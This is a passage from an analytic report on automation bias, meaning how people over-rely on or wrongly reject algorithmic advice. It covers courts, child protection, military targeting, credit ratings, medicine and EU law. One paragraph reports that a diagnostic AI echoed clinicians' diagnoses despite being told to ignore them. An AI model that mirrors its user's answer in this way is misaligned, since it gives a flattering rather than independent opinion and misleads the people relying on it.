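Supporters expected these scores to reduce the number of people in jail before trial. The results have been modest, largely because judges differ so much in how often they follow the scores, according to the review of research in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). Kentucky made pretrial scores mandatory in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that this changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases, and that even these changes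 faded as judges returned to their old habits.

That is evidence that the judges didn't simply obey the scores, but it doesn't show that they were right to depart from them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so some judges apparently have useful information that the algorithm lacks.

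Overrides can also treat people unequally. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a Kentucky study in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They also describe research on sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had made some recommended sentences too long or too short. For violent offences, judges tended to discount the recommendations that were too long but follow those that were too short.

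### The fault in Allegheny County

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied what child-protection workers in Allegheny County did when a risk score was wrong. Since August 2016, the workers who answer the county's hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report. One formula estimates each child's chance of being reported again, and another estimates the chance of being removed from home. The screen shows the highest score from either formula for any child in the report. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen also shows a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

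For more than a year, a software fault fed some wrong values, often zeros, into the formulas. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the displayed and the correct ones.

The workers investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory label and 57% of those labeled by mistake. They did better when the software fault made a score too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Of the families they visited in that range, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low and to only 15% of the others. The workers seem to have picked out families who needed help, apparently without knowing that the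 software was faulty.

The 57% is less reassuring because it is well above the 45% of reports that workers investigated overall, so some workers may have followed the mistaken label. But many of the mislabeled families probably had correct scores just below 18, and workers might have investigated them without a label. No comparison group saw the same reports without scores, so the no-aid test can't show whether workers followed the label.

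The score did change workers' behaviour. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the families whose correct score would have triggered a mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The later rate was about the same even when the fault had made the displayed score much too low. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated fewer of those families. One possible explanation is that the new system led workers to read the records more carefully, though the study didn't test this.

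These workers had advantages that other users of scores may lack. They heard the call or read an account of it, could open the original records, and in many cases had done the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who have always had a score would do as well. The "correct" score was only a correctly calculated prediction, so a decision that agreed with it was not necessarily right.

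### Trials of child-protection scores

Randomised trials give better evidence of whether scores help. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one from a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 families in the trial, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

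Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall and didn't simply investigate more of the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that they put less effort into looking up a family's history and more into checking whether its circumstances had changed. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate relies on modelling because the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided.

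In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, officials acted on high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, gave supervisors risk scores for a random subset of 4,752 referred children. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest, and later reports of maltreatment fell. This looks like appropriate reliance, but the fall in reports is weaker evidence than a fall in injuries, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that might be reported.

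In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of recorded meetings in Douglas County, also in Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports and had a risk score for some of them. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own judgment, they explained it away, for example by saying that the algorithm put too much weight on the family's past. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

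Ignoring the middle scores was partly sensible. In Douglas County, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of entering foster care within two years, and those with a score of 20 had only a 35% chance, so workers could hardly decide whether to send an investigator from a middling score alone. Explaining away every score that conflicted with the team's own judgment is harder to defend, because the team then uses the score only to confirm what it already thinks. But the researchers recorded these meetings soon after the county introduced the score, so the workers had seen little evidence of how well it worked.

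### Selective adherence

People may also follow a score when it fits a prejudice and doubt it otherwise. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence and report three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for it. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that should have made them doubt the prediction.

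In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the human expert's. The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result. But participants were more willing to follow a negative prediction when the teacher was from an ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. Again the algorithm had no special influence, and this time there was no sign of selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants wary. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk model that took nationality into account, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. This explanation is plausible, but nobody ran the experiment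 on civil servants before the scandal, so they might not have shown the pattern then either.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe their main result as no evidence of automation bias. Their experiments are a version of what this report calls the colleague test. They show that the word "algorithm" didn't make people defer more, but they don't show whether people gave the prediction the right weight. Someone who ignored every warning sign would count as unbiased if they would have done the same with a human expert.

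Selective adherence is a problem for any policy that relies on human review to correct a biased score. If a score is too harsh on a minority and the reviewer shares the prejudice behind it, she will overrule it least often in the cases where it is most unfair. The judges in Kentucky show that discretion can also add unequal treatment beyond any already in the score.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

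Military and intelligence analysts often must identify objects quickly from poor images. Horowitz and Kahn simulated these conditions in their nine-country experiment. The 9,000 participants did the same task as the West Point cadets, judging aircraft before and after advice. They practised five times and then judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. The advice was wrong half the time.

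Participants changed 23% of their answers. With advice from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts strike a better balance.

The rates alone don't support that conclusion, because they count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. A person who switches 25% of the time may be using the advice better than one who switches 16%. Horowitz and Kahn also report how often changes were correct among people who had done badly in practice. After an AI's advice, about half of the changes were correct among those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew most. This suggests that those who knew more had better judgement, but few participants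 had much background in AI, so the figure for experts is imprecise.

The participants were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that these participants are a fair substitute for the junior personnel who would do this work, since anyone can learn to match wing shapes. But real analysts have training and colleagues, and they know that a mistake could kill someone.

### The West Point comparison

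In the later West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and young members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The 516 and 1,592 trials include some in which nobody could have made a harmful switch, because the AI was right or the person's first answer was already wrong. The rates of rejecting correct advice, 44% for cadets and 45% for the public, both seem to include people who already agreed with the advice.

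The table makes a rough correction, which assumes that the advice was right in half of the trials and that people's first answers were as accurate as during practice, when the cadets got 77% right and the public 52%.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, advice wrong | 199 | 414 |
| Changed to the wrong answer | 20 (10%) | 143 (35%) |
| First answer wrong, advice right | 59 | 382 |
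| Changed to the right answer | 29 (49%) | 78 (20%) |
| Kept the wrong answer | 30 (51%) | 304 (80%) |

On these assumptions, people still rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice (30 cases to 20 among the cadets, 304 to 143 among the public). But the two groups no longer look alike, since the cadets accepted about half of the corrections they needed and the public only a fifth. The real figures could differ a good deal, because the practice rounds had no time limit and first answers were probably less accurate under time pressure.

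Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education in AI and military decision-making may explain their lower error rate. Their analysis gives this little support, because people's background in AI didn't predict whether they followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways, since the cadets were all at one American academy and took part in 2025, while the public came from nine countries and took part in 2022. Neither experiment could measure omission errors, because people could revise an answer only after seeing advice.

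Accepting a wrong automated assessment and rejecting a correct one have both led to deaths in war. In 2003, the automated identification system of Patriot missile batteries made errors that crews accepted, which contributed to two accidents that killed three allied airmen. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

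### Credit ratings before 2008

In the early 2000s, investment analysts widely deferred to credit ratings. A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the safest. Banks bundled thousands of home loans together and sold claims on the repayments, and agencies such as Moody's rated many of these claims AAA. The ratings were only partly automated, because the agencies used statistical models but committees made the final decisions.

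The official US inquiry into the financial crisis reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it rated AAA in 2006.

One cause was the assumption that home loans in different places wouldn't fail together. Suppose an investor loses money only if two pools of loans both fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. Her risk is 1% if the pools are independent and 10% if they always fail together. When house prices fell across the United States, the outcome was much closer to the second case. The AAA rating's reputation was also based mainly on ordinary company and government bonds, so investors who trusted it on these new securities were relying on a record that didn't include them.

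Some evidence suggests that buyers of AAA mortgage securities didn't look beyond the rating. In *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?* (2009), Manuel Adelino examined whether the interest rates that investors demanded on mortgage securities predicted how the securities later performed. Higher rates predicted worse performance among lower-rated securities, so investors had evidently noticed some of the risk, but the rates on AAA securities did not predict performance.

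But buyers had reasons to accept a rating they doubted. Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many funds were allowed to buy only those securities. A fund manager could point to the rating if an AAA security failed, but if she refused to buy it, she would earn less than her rivals during the boom. The agencies had a conflict of interest too, because the banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings.

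Prices suggest that some investors bought mortgage securities at a slightly better price even though they suspected the ratings were inflated. He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that between 2004 and 2006 investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities, including AAA-rated ones, from large issuers. Those issuers brought the agencies the most business, and their securities later lost more value.

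Incentives can't explain everything, because many people in the industry seem to have believed in the boom. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looked at how managers who worked with mortgage securities bought and sold their own homes. The managers showed little sign of expecting a crash, even with their own money at stake. This is evidence of what they thought about house prices, not ratings, but it makes it unlikely that most of them knew the ratings were worthless.

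Incentives seem to explain better than automation bias why deference to the ratings was so widespread and lasted so long. They explain why institutions that could afford to examine the loans often didn't, and why doubts affected the price more than the decision to buy. Automation bias may describe some of the individual analysts who relied on the AAA rating alone. For many others, accepting the rating was profitable or required by their employer's rules, so a warning about over-trust would have changed little.

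### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people were killed, over 100 of them under 12, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The building had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but a wall had separated it from the compound for about a decade.

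American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and rank targets. Anthropic's AI model Claude was one of its components. The question is whether the people planning the strike relied on the system instead of checking the target themselves.

Pentagon investigators reportedly found too much reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence and old satellite images, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Press reports of these findings are based on unnamed officials. Staff at US Central Command apparently expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

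Palantir answers that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Military Times reports that some former military officials blame people rather than AI for the strike because, they say, staff had given Maven stale information. A Ukrainian drone maker told the same outlet that the main problem was how close the school was to a military site, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike.

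The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't show that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. It also isn't publicly known whether Maven proposed this target, how highly Maven ranked it, or what any person checked before approving it.

If the account of what the staff expected is right, part of the failure can fairly be called automation bias. The staff would have made an omission error by treating the absence of a warning as proof that the intelligence was current, when the software wasn't checking that. Contrary evidence was also available in satellite images, which showed a playground and separate entrances.

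The no-aid test makes the case less clear, because staff in 2026 might have made the same error with paper files. An outdated database can also mislead people who have no AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had misidentified the building, and military databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

AI may have contributed more through speed. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked on those targets at once, and some of the planning probably predated the war, so we can't tell from this average how long anyone spent on the school. But a commander who sets such a pace limits how much the staff can check, whether or not they trust the software. In March more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon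 whether a person had verified the target. Knowing that would tell us more about automation bias than knowing whether Maven had suggested it.

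## What reduces over-reliance

Employers and designers have tried to reduce over-reliance by training people, adding a second person, delaying the machine's answer, explaining it or attaching a warning to it. Lawmakers have mostly relied on human reviewers. All these measures take time and can lead people to reject correct advice along with wrong advice. An experiment with only wrong advice would miss the rejection of correct advice, because someone who ignored the machine completely would get a perfect score.

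### Training and a second crew member

Skitka tested several remedies together in a follow-up to her experiment with eighty students. Each of 144 students flew four simulated flights; 48 students flew alone and the rest in pairs. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, and all the students knew that the gauges and the map were always right. Skitka told a third of the crews that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another third that they must. She also required the remaining crews to check, and taught them that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

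| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, and learned about the errors | 2.59 |

Learning about the errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training. Skitka reports that it also worked significantly better than the order to check, but scores varied so much within each group that chance could easily explain the difference between the group averages of 2.59 and 3.31. She also showed half of the crews the word "Verify" with every instruction. This made no difference, because the word appeared with both right and wrong instructions and so didn't help the students tell which ones to doubt.

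None of this reduced omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whatever their training. A trained student knows when to check an instruction and what to look at, but she has no such cue when the aid misses an event.

Pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. If two people each miss 31% of events (1.85 out of six) and watch independently, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The second student evidently fell far short of an independent check. However, only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. The experiment therefore tested a busy assistant, as many second checkers are, rather than someone whose only job is to look for the aid's mistakes.

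Training may do less for professionals than for students. The physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, suggests having clinicians practise with deliberately wrong AI advice. This idea has some support from the simulator finding that people catch more failures when automation's reliability varies. But an aid that fails every few minutes in a classroom could teach doctors to distrust one that rarely fails on the ward, so a test of such a course should include plenty of correct advice.

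### Accountability

Holding people accountable should give them more reason to check for errors. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they tried this with airline pilots, but in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. Perhaps pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so the researchers' instructions added little.

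Over-reliance probably also depends on what people are held accountable for. A doctor has reason to follow good advice and reject bad advice if her hospital reviews her accuracy over hundreds of cases, but if it investigates only the cases that ended badly, she has reason to prefer whichever choice is easier to defend.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing designs make people put in some mental effort before they accept software's answer. For example, a doctor might have to write down her own diagnosis first, so that she has something to compare the software's answer with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the suggestion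 and an explanation appeared straight away. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that designs which reduced over-reliance also made people less willing to accept correct suggestions. Users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

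Forcing designs don't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. In it, three of these designs failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations caused, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders directly in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They asked 153 primary care physicians to give up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions. Some physicians answered alone and then again with the AI's suggestion. Others saw the suggestion first and then reconsidered after it disappeared from the screen. The AI was right about 79% of the time. In a parallel experiment, the researchers asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin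 cancer, from a harmless mole.

Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images where the AI was right. Showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential physicians by 19 percentage points when the answer came with a written explanation. Among lay people, the average rise was about 8 points, which was not significant after statistical adjustment.

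The 19-point difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The study split the physicians into eight groups of about 19, so the difference amounts to roughly four people. The "deferential" label is also crude. Physicians working alone put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so one who never looked at the AI would still get two images in a row wrong about 78% of the time. Many physicians labeled deferential may just have found the photographs hard. But this problem affects both orders, so it doesn't explain why the AI-first groups had more physicians with that label.

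Judging first made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment. For lay people, the results ruled out a difference of more than about 3 points. For physicians, the effect could plausibly have been anything from a gain of 9 points to a loss of 5.

In another trial, clinicians did at least as well when the AI answered first as when they did. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), gave 70 American clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnoses with theirs. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, but the difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

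The researchers in this trial didn't plant errors, and the AI alone scored 87%, compared with 75% for clinicians without it. Deferring to such an adviser usually pays. The two trials are therefore compatible. Seeing the AI's answer first may well increase deference, and deference helps or harms depending on who is more accurate. (The 75% comes from the first answers of clinicians who then saw the AI's opinion, so part of their later improvement may come from having a second go.)

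Cases took about a minute longer when the clinician went first (688 seconds against 631), though this difference wasn't significant. The AI also received the clinician's answer in these cases, and this apparently influenced its output even though Everett and colleagues had told the model to ignore it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. An AI answer that repeats the clinician's is of little use as a second opinion. Software can avoid this by generating the AI's answer before it receives the clinician's, and displaying it only after the clinician has committed to an answer.

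### When explanations help and when they persuade

An explanation can help people reject a wrong answer by exposing a bad reason for it, but this depends largely on how easy the explanation is to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For example, following a route marked on a maze is much quicker than finding one. A paragraph on why a mole looks cancerous doesn't save effort in the same way, because the reader still has to judge whether the mole's border is irregular.

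Lay people in the skin experiment saw either the AI's bare answer or one of three kinds of explanation, including one written by a language model. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Answer with written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. Their overall accuracy was still higher because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. At these rates, a written explanation would lead to higher accuracy than a bare answer as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between the types of explanation, so the advantage in the last column may be due to chance.

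DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that physicians gained 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 with the AI's answer alone, but the difference was not significant. Wrong answers barely reduced their accuracy. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

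That is plausible, but physicians who are right 11.5% of the time on their own have little accuracy to lose. The 320 medical students who did the same task are better support for Xu's view, because they relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Written explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI.

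*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that dermatologists trusted an AI more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when its output came with explanations. The added trust is an improvement only if they had trusted the AI too little before. In an experiment that the sepsis review describes, clinicians became less accurate when they used a systematically biased model, and explanations did not fully restore their accuracy.

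*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that explanations and forcing designs are both flawed because they still focus on the machine's one recommendation. It proposes software that helps people weigh several hypotheses instead. For the man with the aching jaw, such a program might list the evidence for and against both a dental abscess and heart disease, without choosing between them. The doctor would have to do more of the reasoning, which takes more time, and she could still overlook a diagnosis that the program left off its list.

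### Accuracy figures and a traffic light

A warning is more useful if it appears mainly when the advice is wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation.

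Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals helped only on the three flawed cases, the gain on those was about 15 points.

The traffic-light signals urged caution but also gave physicians further opinions on each case. According to the trial registration filed by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models rated each recommendation, and their average set the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above this but below 100%, and green meant all three models were completely confident. Two of the models came from other companies, but the third was GPT-5.1, which had also supplied the advice.

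The trial had no third group that saw only the accuracy figure, so it can't separate the effect of this extra information from the effect of a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Skitka's "Verify" prompt, which carried no information about particular instructions, had no effect, so the extra information probably accounts for much of the trial's effect. If so, a hospital might do better still by having the other models correct the advice before a doctor sees it.

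Real errors could also be harder to flag. The researchers inserted these errors on purpose, whereas a model is more likely to fail to detect its own mistakes, as perhaps are other models trained on similar text. Real errors are also rarer. Suppose a red light appears on 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. When half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are justified. When 5% are wrong, only 30% are, and doctors may begin to dismiss them as they dismiss drug alerts.

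### The human reviewer in European law

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to catch the errors of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or claims for benefits. *Article 14* requires the companies that supply these systems to enable human overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the Act calls automation bias.

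This clause is about awareness and sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch. A provider might try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual. Skitka's results suggest that properly teaching people about the bias would reduce commission errors but not omission errors, and that a standing reminder on the screen would reduce neither.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and examines how hard the awareness duty would be to enforce. Employers largely control the context. A software company can warn a benefits officer about over-reliance, but her employer decides how many claims she must process in a day.

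Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second person helped so little in Skitka's experiment. But the rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, and these are among the most likely uses of the technology.

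None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and benefits. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also relaxed a separate duty on training, so employers must still take measures to support their staff's learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

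### How liability can encourage deference

The threat of a lawsuit can push a doctor towards agreeing with the software, though it should also make her careful. If she overrules the software and is wrong, the patient's lawyer can show that it was right, whereas if she follows it and it is wrong, she can at least say she used the tool her hospital gave her.

Suppose she expects the first kind of error to cost her three times as much as the second. If p is the chance that the software is wrong in this case, she protects herself by overruling it only when

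p × 1 > (1 − p) × 3,

which means when p is above 75%. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the software is wrong, she would serve the patient better by overruling it, assuming the two errors would do the patient equal harm. But following it is safer for her.

The way doctors use AI also affects how people judge them. In a 2026 mock-jury study of 282 people, about 75% faulted a radiologist who read a scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and 53% faulted one who had also read it beforehand. This gives radiologists a legal reason to form their own opinion first, which discourages deference to the AI. But it requires an extra reading of every scan, and more than half of the jurors still faulted the radiologist who did this. The study measured blame, so it doesn't show that reading twice catches more disease.

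### Whether reviewers keep their skill

A reviewer can catch a machine's errors only if she can still do the task herself. The best-known evidence that this ability may fade is a Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI. The Hungarian news site Life.hu reports that the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies and did not prove that AI caused the fall. With that many examinations, chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but a change in patients or workload might.

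According to the same article, a 2026 Norwegian study of 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors found no significant change in unaided performance. It had more examinations than the Polish study but fewer doctors, so the habits of one or two could have affected the result. Hospitals may also have used the AI differently. The two studies don't settle whether loss of skill is common, and neither can show what happens to doctors who train with AI from the start and never learn to work without it.

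The obvious precaution is for doctors to practise regularly without the aid, but they may then miss something in a patient that the aid would have found. Where the task allows it, they can avoid this risk by making their own judgement before looking at the AI's answer. A radiologist can read a stored image twice, but an endoscopist would have to pass the camera through the bowel again.

### When more checking lowers accuracy

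A reviewer fixes some of a machine's wrong answers and spoils some of its right ones. Review lowers accuracy when

share of wrong answers × chance of fixing one < share of right answers × chance of spoiling one.

Suppose a reviewer fixes 40% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones. The table gives the results for 100 cases.

| Machine's accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
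|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 2.4 | 85.6% |
| 90% | 4.0 | 2.7 | 91.3% |
| 95% | 2.0 | 2.9 | 94.2% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 3.0 | 96.4% |

This reviewer improves the results of a machine that is right 90% of the time but slightly worsens those of one that is right 95% of the time. Her effect changes from helpful to harmful at about 93% accuracy. She is equally careful with both machines, but the more accurate one gives her fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. A remedy that only makes her more suspicious could raise both the rate at which she fixes errors and the rate at which she spoils right answers, and the second rate matters more when the machine is accurate.

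In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI clearly improved the clinicians' answers. When they saw its opinion after giving their own, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But the clinicians who worked with the AI scored no higher than the AI alone, so there was no sign that they improved its answers.

Review can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy, as long as the errors a reviewer fixes are much more dangerous than those she introduces. For example, she may catch a lethal dose but also make several needless phone calls to the pharmacy. She also does better if she concentrates on cases where she has information the machine lacks. To find out whether review helps, a hospital has to record the machine's original answer, the reviewer's final answer and what turned out to be true, but many keep only the final decision.
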